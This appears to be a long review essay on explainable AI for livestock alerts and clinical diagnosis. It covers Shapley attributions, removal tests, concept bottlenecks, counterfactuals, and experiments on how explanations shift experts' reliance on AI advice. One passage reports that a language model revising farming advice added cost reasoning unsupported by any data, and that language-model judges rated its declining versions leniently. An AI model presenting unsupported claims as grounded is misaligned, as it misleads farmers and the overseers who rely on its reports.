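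Random checks of 15 in 100 diagnoses would miss most mistakes. If ten of the 100 were wrong, the checks would find one or two on average, and about one time in five they would find none. But the checks would keep the agronomist in practice, and over several hundred diagnoses they would give a fair estimate of how often the system is wrong. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review by Romeo and Conti (2026), gives some support for the general idea. It concludes that explanations often fail to reduce automation bias, while more effort on verification makes people less complacent about wrong recommendations.

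Livestock farmers could benefit from random checks because the alerts they choose to check are unrepresentative. Two thirds of the alerts that Buma's farmers had checked were clinical mastitis, compared with 9% of all their alerts, so their own checks would have made the system seem far more accurate than it was. If persuasive explanations also influenced which cows farmers visited, their impression could become even less accurate. Checking 15% of alerts at random would have taken two or three visits a day on the Kentucky farms. That is manageable on most days, but those farmers already left most alerts unchecked. To find out how many sick cows the system missed, farmers would also need to visit some unflagged cows.

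### Whether past cases answer the objection

Participants in Sequeira's study caught the wrong diagnosis only when they saw a past case. This suggests, in reply to the fourth view, that the problem lies with explanations people can't check. Fok and Weld's theory supports this reply. They list 29 comparisons from earlier experiments, few of them with professionals. In all five comparisons where the explanation let people verify the answer, people with explanations did better than both people alone and the AI alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people using the AI without explanations did too. However, Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, when the results of the experiments were already public.

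Their list also creates a problem for the reply. One of the 24 comparisons used similar past examples to explain how software had classified images, and Fok and Weld put it among those that did not allow verification.

The experiment by Casolin and colleagues gives a stronger reason for doubt. They asked 274 people, mostly students and online workers, to identify birds in photos. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and made a final choice. The AI was right about 58% of the time. Some participants saw no explanation, some saw a heatmap-like attribution, some saw two similar photos from the AI's training data, and some saw the similar photos with attributions on them. The table shows how often participants kept a right first answer when the AI was wrong, and how often they switched from a wrong answer to the right one when the AI was right.

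| Explanation | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Switched from a wrong answer to right advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 41.1% |
| Attribution | 83.7% | 33.1% |
| Similar photos | 79.3% | 49.0% |
| Similar photos with attributions | 72.7% | 50.4% |

People who saw similar photos gave up a right answer in about 21% of cases, compared with 11% for people who saw no explanation. The difference was statistically significant when Casolin and colleagues combined the two groups that saw similar photos. These groups also switched to right advice more often than the attribution group. Similar photos seem to have made the AI's suggestions more persuasive whether they were right or wrong, and final accuracy was no higher than without explanations.

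This is the opposite of what Sequeira found, and it comes from a much larger study. The participants differed in expertise, since an agronomist knows what black rot looks like and most people can't tell similar birds apart. But expertise may not be enough to protect people from wrong advice. According to Casolin and colleagues, an earlier study of bird identification found that experts were more easily misled by convincing examples that accompanied wrong advice.

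Examples may mislead people because of how the software chooses them. In the bird experiment, it picked the training photos that the model scored as most similar to the photo being identified. If a feature of the bird had misled the model, the chosen photos would probably share that feature, and a person comparing them would find the resemblance convincing. A fairer comparison would also include the closest example of the next most likely species or disease. Fok and Weld make a similar point about a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. They predict that showing the shortest path to each exit will help people judge the AI's answer, but that showing the path to only one won't.

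Other experiments suggest that the ranking of formats can vary, and that explanations don't always make people accept more wrong advice. In a clinical experiment, *Fool Me Once?* (2024), people agreed with wrong advice more often when it came with a text explanation than with a heatmap. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but barely changed how often people overruled wrong advice.

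For livestock alerts, the reply must also set a stricter standard for what the farmer can check. The first squirts of milk from the left rear quarter show whether the cow has clinical mastitis now, so checking them is a better test than confirming that conductivity in that quarter is high, which is not enough. Past cases might be useful to a farmer as a short record of what happened after similar alerts, for example that four of the last twenty cows with such readings had visible mastitis. This record would include the system's failures and give the farmer a reason to examine the cow before treating her.

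## Whether an explanation reports what the classifier did

An explanation can be true of the cow without describing what triggered the alert, and a farmer usually can't tell the difference. Researchers with access to the classifier have two main ways to find out what it responded to. They can estimate how much each input contributed to the output, or they can remove an input and see whether the output changes. Livestock researchers seem to have relied mostly on the first method, although the second is a more direct test.

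### Dividing the credit for an alert

Livestock studies usually calculate Shapley values with a set of methods called SHAP. The formula behind them is:

share of input i = sum, over every set S of the other inputs, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set S, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in S. An exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every positive whole number below it, so 3! is 6, and 0! is defined as 1. The formula averages over every possible order of inputs, as described in the first section.

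A hypothetical mastitis score uses two inputs, conductivity and a drop in milk yield. The score is 0.05 with neither input, 0.25 with conductivity alone, 0.15 with the drop in yield alone, and 0.75 with both.

| Order | Conductivity adds | Yield drop adds |
|---|---|---|
| Conductivity first | 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20 | 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50 |
| Yield drop first | 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60 | 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 |
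| Average (Shapley value) | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The two shares add up to 0.70, the full rise from 0.05 to 0.75. They would also add up to the full rise for a useless classifier, so the sum is no evidence that the score is any good. The shares also don't show how the two readings combine. High conductivity alone raises the score by 0.20, and the yield drop alone raises it by 0.10. The remaining 0.40 appears only when both are present, and the formula splits it equally between them. A farmer who reads "conductivity: 0.40" can't tell that high conductivity alone would have produced a score of only 0.25.

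A classifier normally needs a value for every input, so the software replaces an omitted input with readings from other cows and averages the resulting scores. The choice of cows can change the shares a great deal.

Suppose the farm adds a second conductivity sensor that always agrees with the first, but the classifier doesn't use it. The *conditional* method fills in missing readings from cows that match this cow on the inputs already included. The second sensor's reading then reveals the first's, so both sensors get the same credit. The *marginal* method fills in missing readings from all the cows, so the unused sensor gets no credit.

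| Situation | First conductivity sensor | Second sensor (unused) | Yield drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, normal week | 0.40 | – | 0.30 |
| Two sensors, conditional method | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Two sensors, marginal method | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 |
| One sensor, heatwave | 0.60 | – | 0 |

With the conditional method, the yield drop replaces conductivity as the main reason, although the classifier's calculation is the same. If the farmer's phone displayed only the main reason, adding a sensor that the classifier doesn't use would change the explanation.

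Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a similar example to prove that an input can receive a conditional share even if the model doesn't depend on it. They recommend the marginal method. They argue that the question is what the inputs do inside the software, so it doesn't matter how the measured traits are related in the real world.

The marginal method has its own problem, because it mixes readings from different cows. It might combine one cow's 14 hours of lying with another's 12 hours of standing and have the classifier score a 26-hour day. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) warns that such combinations may be physically impossible, and *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both methods raise serious issues. The marginal method is still better for finding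 out what a classifier used, since it gives no credit to unused inputs. But it is likely to produce unrealistic combinations often on farms, because it breaks the links between readings that change together, as when a feverish cow eats less, ruminates less and gives less milk.

The credit each reading gets also depends on the comparison group, or *baseline*. The last row of the table assumes a heatwave that has cut every cow's yield as much as this cow's. Compared with the herd that week, her yield drop is not unusual and gets no credit. The baseline score is now 0.15, and conductivity gets credit for the whole rise from 0.15 to 0.75. Compared with the herd in a normal week, the same yield drop gets 0.30. Both answers are correct, but a farmer needs to know which comparison the software made.

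*Machine Learning and SHapley Additive exPlanation-Based Interpretation for Predicting Mastitis* (2026) explains why one cow on a large dairy farm in northeast China scored 0.839 when the baseline was −0.745 (the scores are not probabilities). The baseline is the average score of the cows in the sample. The researchers had selected 68 cows with mastitis and 154 healthy ones, so mastitis was far more common in their data than in a herd on an ordinary day. If the cow had been compared with an ordinary herd, the baseline would probably have been lower, and her readings would have received different shares of the gap between it and her score.

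Other attribution methods involve similar choices. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that none is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks. When two methods ranked the inputs for the same prediction, the median correlation between their rankings was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to publish their assumptions along with the attributions. An alert has little room for that, but a manufacturer could at least write "compared with this cow's last ten days" or "compared with the herd today".

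### Removing an input

In the removal test, if an explanation names conductivity, the tester removes the conductivity reading, leaves everything else as it was, and runs the classifier again. The output should change more than it does when the tester removes an input the explanation did not name. If the output barely changes, the explanation probably named an input that did not matter.

In the invented case, removing conductivity lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.15, and removing the yield drop lowers it to 0.25, so both reasons pass the removal test. The score falls by 0.60 and 0.50, which are larger than the Shapley values of 0.40 and 0.30 and add up to more than the whole rise. This is because Shapley values divide credit for the rise among the inputs, while the removal test measures how much the score depends on one input when all the others are present. Someone who wants to know whether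 the cow would have been on the list without her high conductivity needs the removal test.

The test can also miss an input that matters. If two sensors carry the same information and the classifier can work with either, removing one changes nothing. The tester might then wrongly conclude that conductivity played no part, a mistake that removing both would reveal. *Null importance* (2026) describes the same mismatch with Shapley values. An input that adds nothing once all the others are present can still receive a nonzero Shapley value, because it adds something to smaller sets of inputs.

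Removing a reading also means replacing it with some other value, so the tester faces the same choice of baseline. But the test takes little effort, and a company could run it on its own alerts without publishing how the alerts work.

### Sheep pain explanations that failed the test

*When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, published in September 2026, reports the most thorough removal test on a livestock classifier. The researchers built the system described in the first section, which judges pain from scores for named facial signs, because the explanations from their first system were almost unrelated to its predictions.

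The study used 484 close-up photos of sheep, of which 334 showed no pain, 126 moderate pain and 24 severe pain. People had labelled the eyes, ears and nose according to the Sheep Pain Facial Expression Scale, which veterinarians use to score pain from signs such as tightening around the eye.

The first system worked in four steps:

1. An image network turned each eye, ear and nose into a list of numbers.
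2. The system compared each list with four clinical phrases for that part of the face, such as "ears rotated backward", and gave each phrase a weight. Computer scientists call these weights *attention*.
3. It blended the phrases according to their weights and added the blend to the numbers from the image.
4. It combined the results for the whole face and predicted the level of pain.

The explanation was a map of the attention weights and a fluent sentence naming clinical signs. It looked convincing because the weights for the eye were all on phrases about eyes, and a learned control that could have blocked those phrases stayed partly open, averaging 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1.

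The researchers then removed one phrase at a time from one part of the face and recalculated the prediction. The output changed by about 0.0001, while the outputs themselves were roughly between 1 and 10. They also checked whether the leading sign for each part of the face pointed the same way as the predicted level of pain. It did so in 28 of 86 cases, or 32.6%. (The abstract describes the leading sign as the one with the most attention, but the results section describes it as the one with the largest effect in the removal test.)

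The leading signs were probably close to random, though the researchers consider the 32.6% match rate worse than chance because a coin toss would match half the time. Three of the four phrases for each part of the face seem to describe pain, and most of the sheep were not in pain. Picking phrases at random would then have matched about 40% of the time, and 28 out of 86 is not clearly below that.

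The system gave each of the four phrases an attention weight of about 0.25, so it added nearly the same blend for every sheep, whatever its face looked like. The map looked orderly only because the researchers had prevented the system from comparing eyes with phrases about ears. The system could make the prediction from the image alone, so training never forced it to use the phrases.

Removing one phrase at a time can't rule out that the other three compensated for it. But the researchers also trained a version without any phrases, and it predicted pain slightly better than the full system. The system therefore didn't need the phrases to predict pain, and the sentences built from them didn't explain its predictions.

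### Forcing the prediction through named signs

The second system is a *concept bottleneck model*, in which the final prediction can use only scores for concepts that people have named. It scores eight possible states of the face: three for the ears, two for the eyes and three for the nose. The classifier receives only these eight scores, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

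The researchers measured the cost of this restriction with Cohen's kappa, which compares the agreement between predicted and true pain levels with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is more informative than accuracy here because a program that labeled every sheep "no pain" would be right 69% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

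| System | Kappa | Accuracy | Signs named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only, no explanation | 0.609 | 83.1% | – |
| Attention to clinical phrases | 0.578 | 81.4% | – |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.524 | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| Bottleneck trained without labels for the signs | 0.528 | 79.1% | 10.9% |
| Bottleneck that scores each part of the face separately | 0.446 | 77.7% | 91.1% |

The bottleneck's kappa is 0.054 below the attention system's and 0.085 below the image-only system's. The best variant reached 0.628, about 0.10 above the bottleneck. These differences are uncertain because kappa varied by 0.05 to 0.08 from one fifth of the photos to the next. A farmer might accept a loss of this size in exchange for explanations that report what the classifier did, but the table gives two reasons to doubt that a bottleneck guarantees them.

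The version trained without labels for the signs predicted pain just as well, but named the signs correctly in only 10.9% of cases. Its classifier still depended on eight scores with clinical names, so the explanation would have passed a removal test. But the score called "ear rotated" no longer tracked rotated ears, because training had turned it into some other clue that helped predict pain. A removal test can therefore show that a score matters, but checking that its name is right requires comparing the scores with labelled faces.

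The other concerns how the parts of the face are scored. In the main version, each part's score also draws on the rest of the face, so a sentence about the eye partly reflects the ears and nose. Scoring the parts separately raised the share of correctly named signs from 80.1% to 91.1%, but lowered kappa from 0.524 to 0.446.

The bottleneck's overall accuracy of 80.1% is lower than a program would achieve by always naming the most common state for each part of the face. Such a program would be right 86.9% of the time, because most ears are relaxed and most eyes are open. But it would miss every partly closed eye and rotated ear, which are rare signs that matter for detecting pain. The bottleneck recognised 59% of the partly closed eyes and 53% of the rotated ears, so a shepherd relying on its explanations would still have missed nearly half of the rotated ears.

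The nose scores were the least reliable. The most severe sign, a tense muzzle shaped like an extended V, appears only once in the dataset. Yet in a set of 12 test photos, the system assigned it to six of the 11 noses, all of them actually relaxed, and each time counted it as evidence that the sheep was not in pain. The system was using the tense-muzzle score to mark something else that pain-free sheep have in common, a problem researchers call *concept leakage*. In a bottleneck the problem is at least visible, since anyone who knows the scale would wonder why a tense muzzle counted as evidence against pain.

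The sentence generated from the scores can also leave something out. In the example from the first section, the system judged a sheep in moderate pain to be pain-free. According to the caption, the system had correctly scored one eye as partly closed, which counted against the "no pain" answer, but the sentence described the eyes only as wide open. The paper's main text contradicts the caption and treats this photo as a correct detection. If the caption is right, the sentence omitted the one sign that might have made a shepherd look again.

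No farmer, shepherd or veterinarian tested either system's explanations. The researchers call the lack of a user study the most important gap in their work. Their results show that convincing reasons can be unfaithful and that a better design can fix part of the problem. They did not test whether people who work with sheep would make better decisions with the faithful version.

### Reasons that no one in the barn can see

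Even faithful attributions may be useless to a farmer if they concern quantities that no one can observe. *An Explainable AI based approach for Monitoring Animal Health* describes classifiers trained on data from movement sensors on the necks of 12 cows in Punjab, India, to recognise whether a cow was standing, lying, ruminating or doing something else. The best classifier was right 94% of the time on the test data.

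One of the inputs given the most credit was "AccX_D3_mean_lag_3". The software calculates it by splitting the cow's forward and backward acceleration into slower and faster components, averaging one of them, and using the value from three data points earlier. A stockperson watching the cow can easily see whether she is standing, but not whether that average was high.

The ranking is fragile. The average credit for the top 20 inputs ranged only from 0.0067 to 0.0062, and the researchers' own stability check marked five of the 20 as unstable. To make the results easier to understand, the researchers summarised them by direction of movement, but their summary for lying cows doesn't match their list. They write that most of the top inputs came from sideways movement, while their list of ten has five inputs from forward and backward movement, four from sideways movement and one from vertical movement.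 They ran no removal test, so the faithfulness of the list depends on the assumptions behind SHAP.

The inputs in the Chinese mastitis study are somewhat easier to translate. The largest contribution to the cow's score, 1.07, came from the "log-transformed variance of deviations" in her daily rumination time over 14 days, which means her rumination had been erratic for two weeks. A farmer could check that on a chart from her collar. The second largest, 0.578, came from how closely one day's swings in conductivity resembled the previous day's. Few farmers could check that or would know what to do about it. The model also missed half the cows with mastitis, and farmers get no explanation for a cow that never sets off an alert.

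An explanation can report exactly how a classifier used its data and still be hard to reconcile with what veterinarians know. *Exploring explanation deficits in subclinical mastitis detection with explainable boosting machines* compared additive models, which produce exact attributions, using either cheap data from milking machines or more expensive measurements of what the milk contained. The models using cheap data could predict subclinical mastitis well, but their explanations were harder to reconcile with veterinary knowledge of the disease. The paper calls this an *explanation deficit*.

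*Applying Machine Learning to Detect Subclinical Mastitis in Cows* (2025), a doctoral thesis from University College Dublin, attributes the deficit to inputs that developers must derive from such data, for example from how a cow's milk flow rises and falls during milking. A manufacturer that wants checkable reasons may therefore have to pay for better sensors, even if cheaper ones detect the disease equally well. That weakens the case for adding explanations to existing alerts as a cheap way to reduce rejection.

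An explanation can also be easy to check and faithful to a model that is hardly better than guessing. *Assessment of reproductive performance in dairy cows using explainable machine learning* (Çelik Gürbulak, Kara and colleagues, 2026) used records of 439 cows from one farm to predict the number of days between calving and first insemination from age and five diseases. The model accounted for about 1% of the variation among cows not used in training. SHAP still ranked the inputs clearly, with age counting for ten times as much as mastitis, which ranked second.

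A farmer could check every item in such an explanation against the cow's age and past illnesses, and the prediction would still be almost useless. Çelik Gürbulak and colleagues describe the work as a demonstration of the method and call for larger datasets before anyone uses it to make decisions about cows. But on a phone, an attribution from this model would look the same as one from a good model, unless the company also published how often each model was right.

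### Explanations that look like advice

*Improving interpretability and applicability of welfare management decisions in dairy cows*, a 2026 preprint, adds a form of explanation closer to what farmers want to know. The researchers trained models to rate cows as good, intermediate or at risk on five aspects of welfare, including mastitis and fertility, using routine milk test readings such as fat, protein, lactose and urea. For cows rated at risk, the software then looked for the smallest change in these readings that would have moved the rating to good. Computer scientists call this a *counterfactual explanation*.

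A counterfactual is easy to test as a claim about the model, because anyone with access to the software can enter the changed readings and see whether the rating changes. The preprint also treats the changes as possible adjustments to how the farm manages the cow, which is riskier. Mastitis lowers the lactose in milk, so a model might well rate a cow as healthy if her lactose were higher. But the infection causes the low lactose, so raising the lactose would not cure the infection. This is another case of Janzing and colleagues' distinction between an input's effect on a program's output and the underlying trait's effect on the cow.

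According to the preprint, most of the counterfactuals were biologically plausible, but some were counterintuitive enough to need an expert's judgement. The plausible ones may be the bigger risk because people are less likely to question them. The researchers have not yet tested the system on farms, and they say it still needs field trials to assess its usability and economic value.

### When a language model rewrites the attributions

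If farmers can't understand attributions, a company could have a language model turn them into ordinary sentences. This adds another step at which the explanation can stop matching what the classifier did. Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried this with data from 26 rice fields on one Japanese farm, in *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation*.

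They trained a model to predict yield from soil, weather and farming practices, and drew a SHAP chart of the 20 most influential inputs. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, received the chart and wrote advice for farmers. Over ten further rounds, it wrote code for extra analyses, received the results and revised its advice. Twelve crop scientists scored all 11 versions from 1 to 7 on seven qualities, without knowing which round each came from. Fourteen language models did the same.

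| Rating | First version | Best version | Last version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop scientists: average of all seven qualities | 3.68 | 4.91 | 2.64 |
| Crop scientists: scientific credibility | 3.75 | 5.33 | 1.92 |
| Crop scientists: attention to costs | 3.08 | 4.67 | 4.50 |
| Language models: average of all seven qualities | 4.78 | 6.21 | 5.18 |

A few rounds of revision helped, and the crop scientists liked the fourth version best. Later versions were longer, more abstract and less credible to them. Reviewers were asked whether the advice considered costs, and that score stayed high to the end because Claude had added economic reasoning, even though the farm's records contained no costs or prices to support it.

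The crop scientists rated the advice on seven qualities, including clarity, specificity and practicality, but not on faithfulness, meaning whether it matched the SHAP chart. A version that named the wrong inputs in confident, sensible prose could therefore have scored well. The ratings show which text the experts preferred, much like the German dairy farmers' ratings of explanation formats.

The language models rated the explanations more leniently than the crop scientists did. They scored the last version above the first, while the scientists scored it well below. A company that relied on language models to approve its explanations might have kept a version that the scientists found barely credible. Newer models may be better at detecting when they lack cost data, but a company would still need to test them.

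The company could run a simple test by checking every factor the text names against the attributions, including whether it raised or lowered the score. It could also apply the removal test to the text, by deleting an input from the attributions and seeing whether the sentence about that input disappears. If the sentence stays, the language model is probably writing from general knowledge about cows or crops.

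### Faithful and checkable explanations compared

The first sheep system could have produced many explanations that were checkable but unfaithful. If it reported a partly closed eye and the shepherd saw one, the shepherd would have trusted the system more, even though the sign had played no part in the prediction.

The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Checkable by the farmer | Not checkable by the farmer |
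|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | GEA's conductivity rule: two quarters of the udder differ by at least 30%, and that difference is what puts the cow on the list. | An average of one component of a cow's neck movement, from three data points earlier, as in *An Explainable AI based approach for Monitoring Animal Health*. (Faithful only if SHAP's assumptions hold, since no one ran a removal test.) |
| **Not faithful** | A sentence about a sheep's eyes or ears from the first system in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, where removing a sign changed the output by about 0.0001. | Hypothetical: "Her movement matches early mastitis in similar herds", attached to an alert that the classifier based on conductivity alone. |

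## Whether explanations help experts accept right outputs and reject wrong ones

An explanation can be faithful and easy to check and still leave a farmer's decision unchanged. To test whether explanations improve decisions, researchers have to show them to only some participants and know which outputs were right. No published field trial appears to have done this for livestock alerts, with either farmers or veterinarians.

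The most relevant studies with veterinarians are about X-rays. In *Comparative evaluation of CAM methods for enhancing explainability in veterinary radiography*, three small-animal veterinarians rated how well eleven kinds of heatmap picked out disease in X-rays of dogs, but their ratings don't show whether a heatmap would have changed a diagnosis. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) describes a controlled experiment that varied when 19 veterinary radiologists saw the AI's findings but gave them no explanations. The evidence on how explanations affect decisions comes from studies of doctors, hospital schedulers and members of the public.

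### Counting only the disagreements

People often agree with a system without relying on it. A farmer who already thinks a cow looks ill will treat her whether or not an alert arrives. The informative cases are those in which the person's first judgement differs from the output. Two rates describe what happens next:

acceptance rate for right outputs = right outputs the person switched to ÷ right outputs the person first disagreed with

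acceptance rate for wrong outputs = wrong outputs the person switched to ÷ wrong outputs the person first disagreed with

If people relied on outputs perfectly appropriately, they would accept 100% of right outputs and 0% of wrong ones. An explanation that raises both acceptance rates equally makes people easier to persuade but no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, colonoscopy and fake videos, covering 1,229 people and almost 42,000 decisions. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they usually kept their own. They switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong.

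Berger and colleagues also give a formula for how often the final decision is right. Here *h* is how often the person is right alone, *a* is how often the AI is right, and *R* and *W* are the acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs:

final accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × (1 − W) + (1 − h) × a × R

The formula assumes that the person and the AI make their mistakes independently, and that nobody abandons an answer the AI agrees with. The AI was right 77% of the time across the datasets. If a person who is right 70% of the time alone accepts right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time when the AI disagrees with them, their final decisions would be right 74.6% of the time, so they would do better to copy the AI. An explanation that raised both acceptance rates by ten points would bring them only to 75.3%. If they accepted all the right advice and rejected all the wrong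 advice, they would reach 93%.

Four of the datasets also include another 50,000 decisions made with explained advice, which came in 16 versions. Berger and colleagues found no clear pattern in whether explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Most of these decisions came from lay people judging reviews of beer, books and hotels. Only one of the 16 versions involved specialists, a group of dermatologists, and their diagnoses were no more accurate with explained advice than with plain advice.

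### Veterinarians who kept their first answer

In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists from the pet healthcare company Mars recorded which of 33 possible findings appeared in each of 40 dog X-rays. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's findings alongside the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's findings and could then revise them.

Those eight changed 70 of their 10,560 answers. That is about 5% of the answers that had differed from the AI's, although the AI was more accurate than they were (94% against 90%). Their final answers still matched the AI's for 89% of findings, but overall agreement is a poor measure of the AI's influence. Only 7% of the findings were present, so two careful readers working separately would agree on most of them.

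The radiologists who saw the AI's findings from the start followed them more often, recording a flagged finding as present 71% of the time, compared with 65% in the other group. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, they were more accurate when the AI was right (96% vs. 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% vs. 66%). These differences are uncertain because there were so few participants, but they suggest that the order of work affected how often radiologists deferred to the AI, not how well they chose when to defer.

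A farmer who saw a cow at morning milking, thought she looked well and then received an alert is like the eight who answered first. If farmers hold on to their first judgement as firmly as those eight did, they will reject most such alerts, whether true or false. Explanations might make them more willing to reconsider, but nobody has tested this with veterinarians or farmers. On a farm with milking robots, the alert may be the farmer's first information about the cow that day, so the risk of deferring too much to it is greater.

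### Hospital staff who liked the explanations

Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested explanations on 16 staff at a German hospital, twelve of whom were ward managers or their assistants. The software suggested changes to a month's shift plan, such as giving a nurse the day off when it forecast too many staff. Each participant accepted or declined six suggestions that came with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six that did not.

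Participants accepted an average of 4.50 of the six suggestions when they were given reasons and 4.44 when they weren't. Their confidence in their decisions was also almost the same, at 5.75 and 5.69 out of 7. Yet 32 of their 49 comments about the explanations were positive and four were negative, and several people said the reasons made them more willing to act on the advice. Surveys that ask farmers which explanations they would trust could also be misleading, because farmers' answers may not match how they respond to alerts.

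Participants wore eye-tracking glasses. With explanations, the share of viewing time they spent on the advice rose from 19% to 24%, while the share they spent on the shift plan, where they could have checked whether a suggestion made sense, fell from 73% to 65%. Rollwagen and colleagues infer that the explanations replaced checking and mainly reassured participants. That is plausible, but people who have more text to read will spend a smaller share of their time on everything else, and the absolute time participants spent on the plan did not change reliably.

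The researchers did not score the suggestions as right or wrong, so the experiment can't show whether people got better at accepting good suggestions and rejecting bad ones. If they accepted one more good suggestion and one fewer bad one, the average would still be 4.5. Reasons such as "reduction of overstaffing" also gave people little basis for judging a suggestion, because they stated the purpose of a change without the numbers behind it.

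Another part of the experiment suggests that farmers could misread a display of how certain an alert is. The software forecast how much care patients would need, and one version drew a shaded band around the forecast to show its uncertainty. When asked to pick the most uncertain days, many participants chose the days when the band was highest instead of widest, even though a note explained how to read it. Their confidence fell from 5.0 to 3.9. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" A frequency, such as "two in ten alerts like this one are right", may be easier to use. Rollwagen and colleagues cite an earlier skin cancer experiment in which frequencies helped people adjust their reliance.

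### Radiologists and a language model's reasoning

The most favourable result with professionals comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a randomised experiment published in 2026. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and a scan. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

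Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who received the plain diagnosis. The next table shows how often each group gave the same diagnosis as the model. Its ranges cover both right and wrong explanations.

| What the radiologists received | Model's own accuracy | Followed it when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong |
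|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the model's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch its errors. Radiologists did catch errors much more often with the reasoning than with the ranked list, which seems to have drawn them towards its first entry. But they followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the plain diagnosis, so the table doesn't show that adding reasoning to a diagnosis helped them catch errors. The table also covers few errors. Over 20 patients, the model was wrong four times with the reasoning, five times with the plain diagnosis and seven times with the list.

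The radiologists saw the model's diagnosis before giving their own, so these rates measure how often they agreed with the model, not how often they accepted its answer after first disagreeing. A radiologist who would have reached the right diagnosis without the model still counts as having followed it.

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers as well as its explanations. When the researchers kept only the patients for whom GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. That comparison leaves out the patients for whom the format mattered most, and the reasoning still had an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for the model's mistakes. But some of the 12 points probably came from better advice, which a livestock company could provide without showing farmers any reasons.

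### True reasons for a wrong diagnosis

Two earlier experiments with chest X-rays help to show whether explanations improve doctors' judgement or only persuade them. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave physicians diagnostic advice with or without a mark on the X-ray showing where the problem was. Their analysis covers 222 physicians. The mark raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among doctors in internal and emergency medicine, who do not specialise in reading X-rays. Among radiologists the gain was 3.4 points, which could be due to chance.

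All the advice in that experiment was right, so a doctor who became more willing to believe anything with a mark on it would have scored as well as one who used the mark to look more closely. The result is encouraging for alerts that show a farmer which quarter of the udder to examine, but the experiment did not test whether marks help experts reject wrong outputs.

The clinical experiment *Fool Me Once?* tested explanations of both right and wrong advice. In it, 85 doctors and medical students, most of them not radiologists, each judged 80 X-rays with advice that was right 70% of the time. They saw the advice alone, with a heatmap, with a text explanation, or with both. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was true of the patient's X-ray, which is different from faithfulness.

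An explanation could therefore be true while the diagnosis was wrong. In such cases, people who read a text explanation were about 10 percentage points more likely to agree with the wrong diagnosis than people who saw no explanation. Heatmaps lowered accuracy by about 5 points when a good heatmap came with a wrong diagnosis or a poor heatmap with a right one. When good explanations came with right diagnoses and poor explanations with wrong ones, text and heatmap together raised accuracy by about 6 points. Across all the X-rays, none of the formats made a significant difference, because the gains and losses cancelled out.

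Participants liked the text explanations best and the heatmaps least. They judged the model with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate on average than the one with text, although the researchers had made all versions equally accurate. Participants also took longer with explanations, spending 43 seconds on an X-ray with text and 36 with advice alone.

The doctors could sometimes recognise bad advice by its bad explanation. Unless the sensor has failed, a farmer will seldom get that clue from a livestock alert, because a statement about a sensor reading is usually true whether or not the cow is ill.

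### Picture puzzles and logic problems

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ran three experiments with lay people. In the first, 27 people solved picture puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then after seeing the AI's choice, and again after seeing its explanation.

| Stage | Right answers | Confidence (1–5) |
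|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved accuracy without changing confidence, whereas the explanation raised only confidence. If the same happened on a farm, the explanation would make the farmer more confident without improving their decisions.

In the second experiment, 100 people worked on similar puzzles, with or without AI advice. In the third, 80 people worked on logic problems from the American law school entrance test. Cohen and colleagues chose the questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten. The next table shows the results for the logic problems, where "Recovered" means the person rejected a wrong answer and found the right one.

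| Support for logic problems | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
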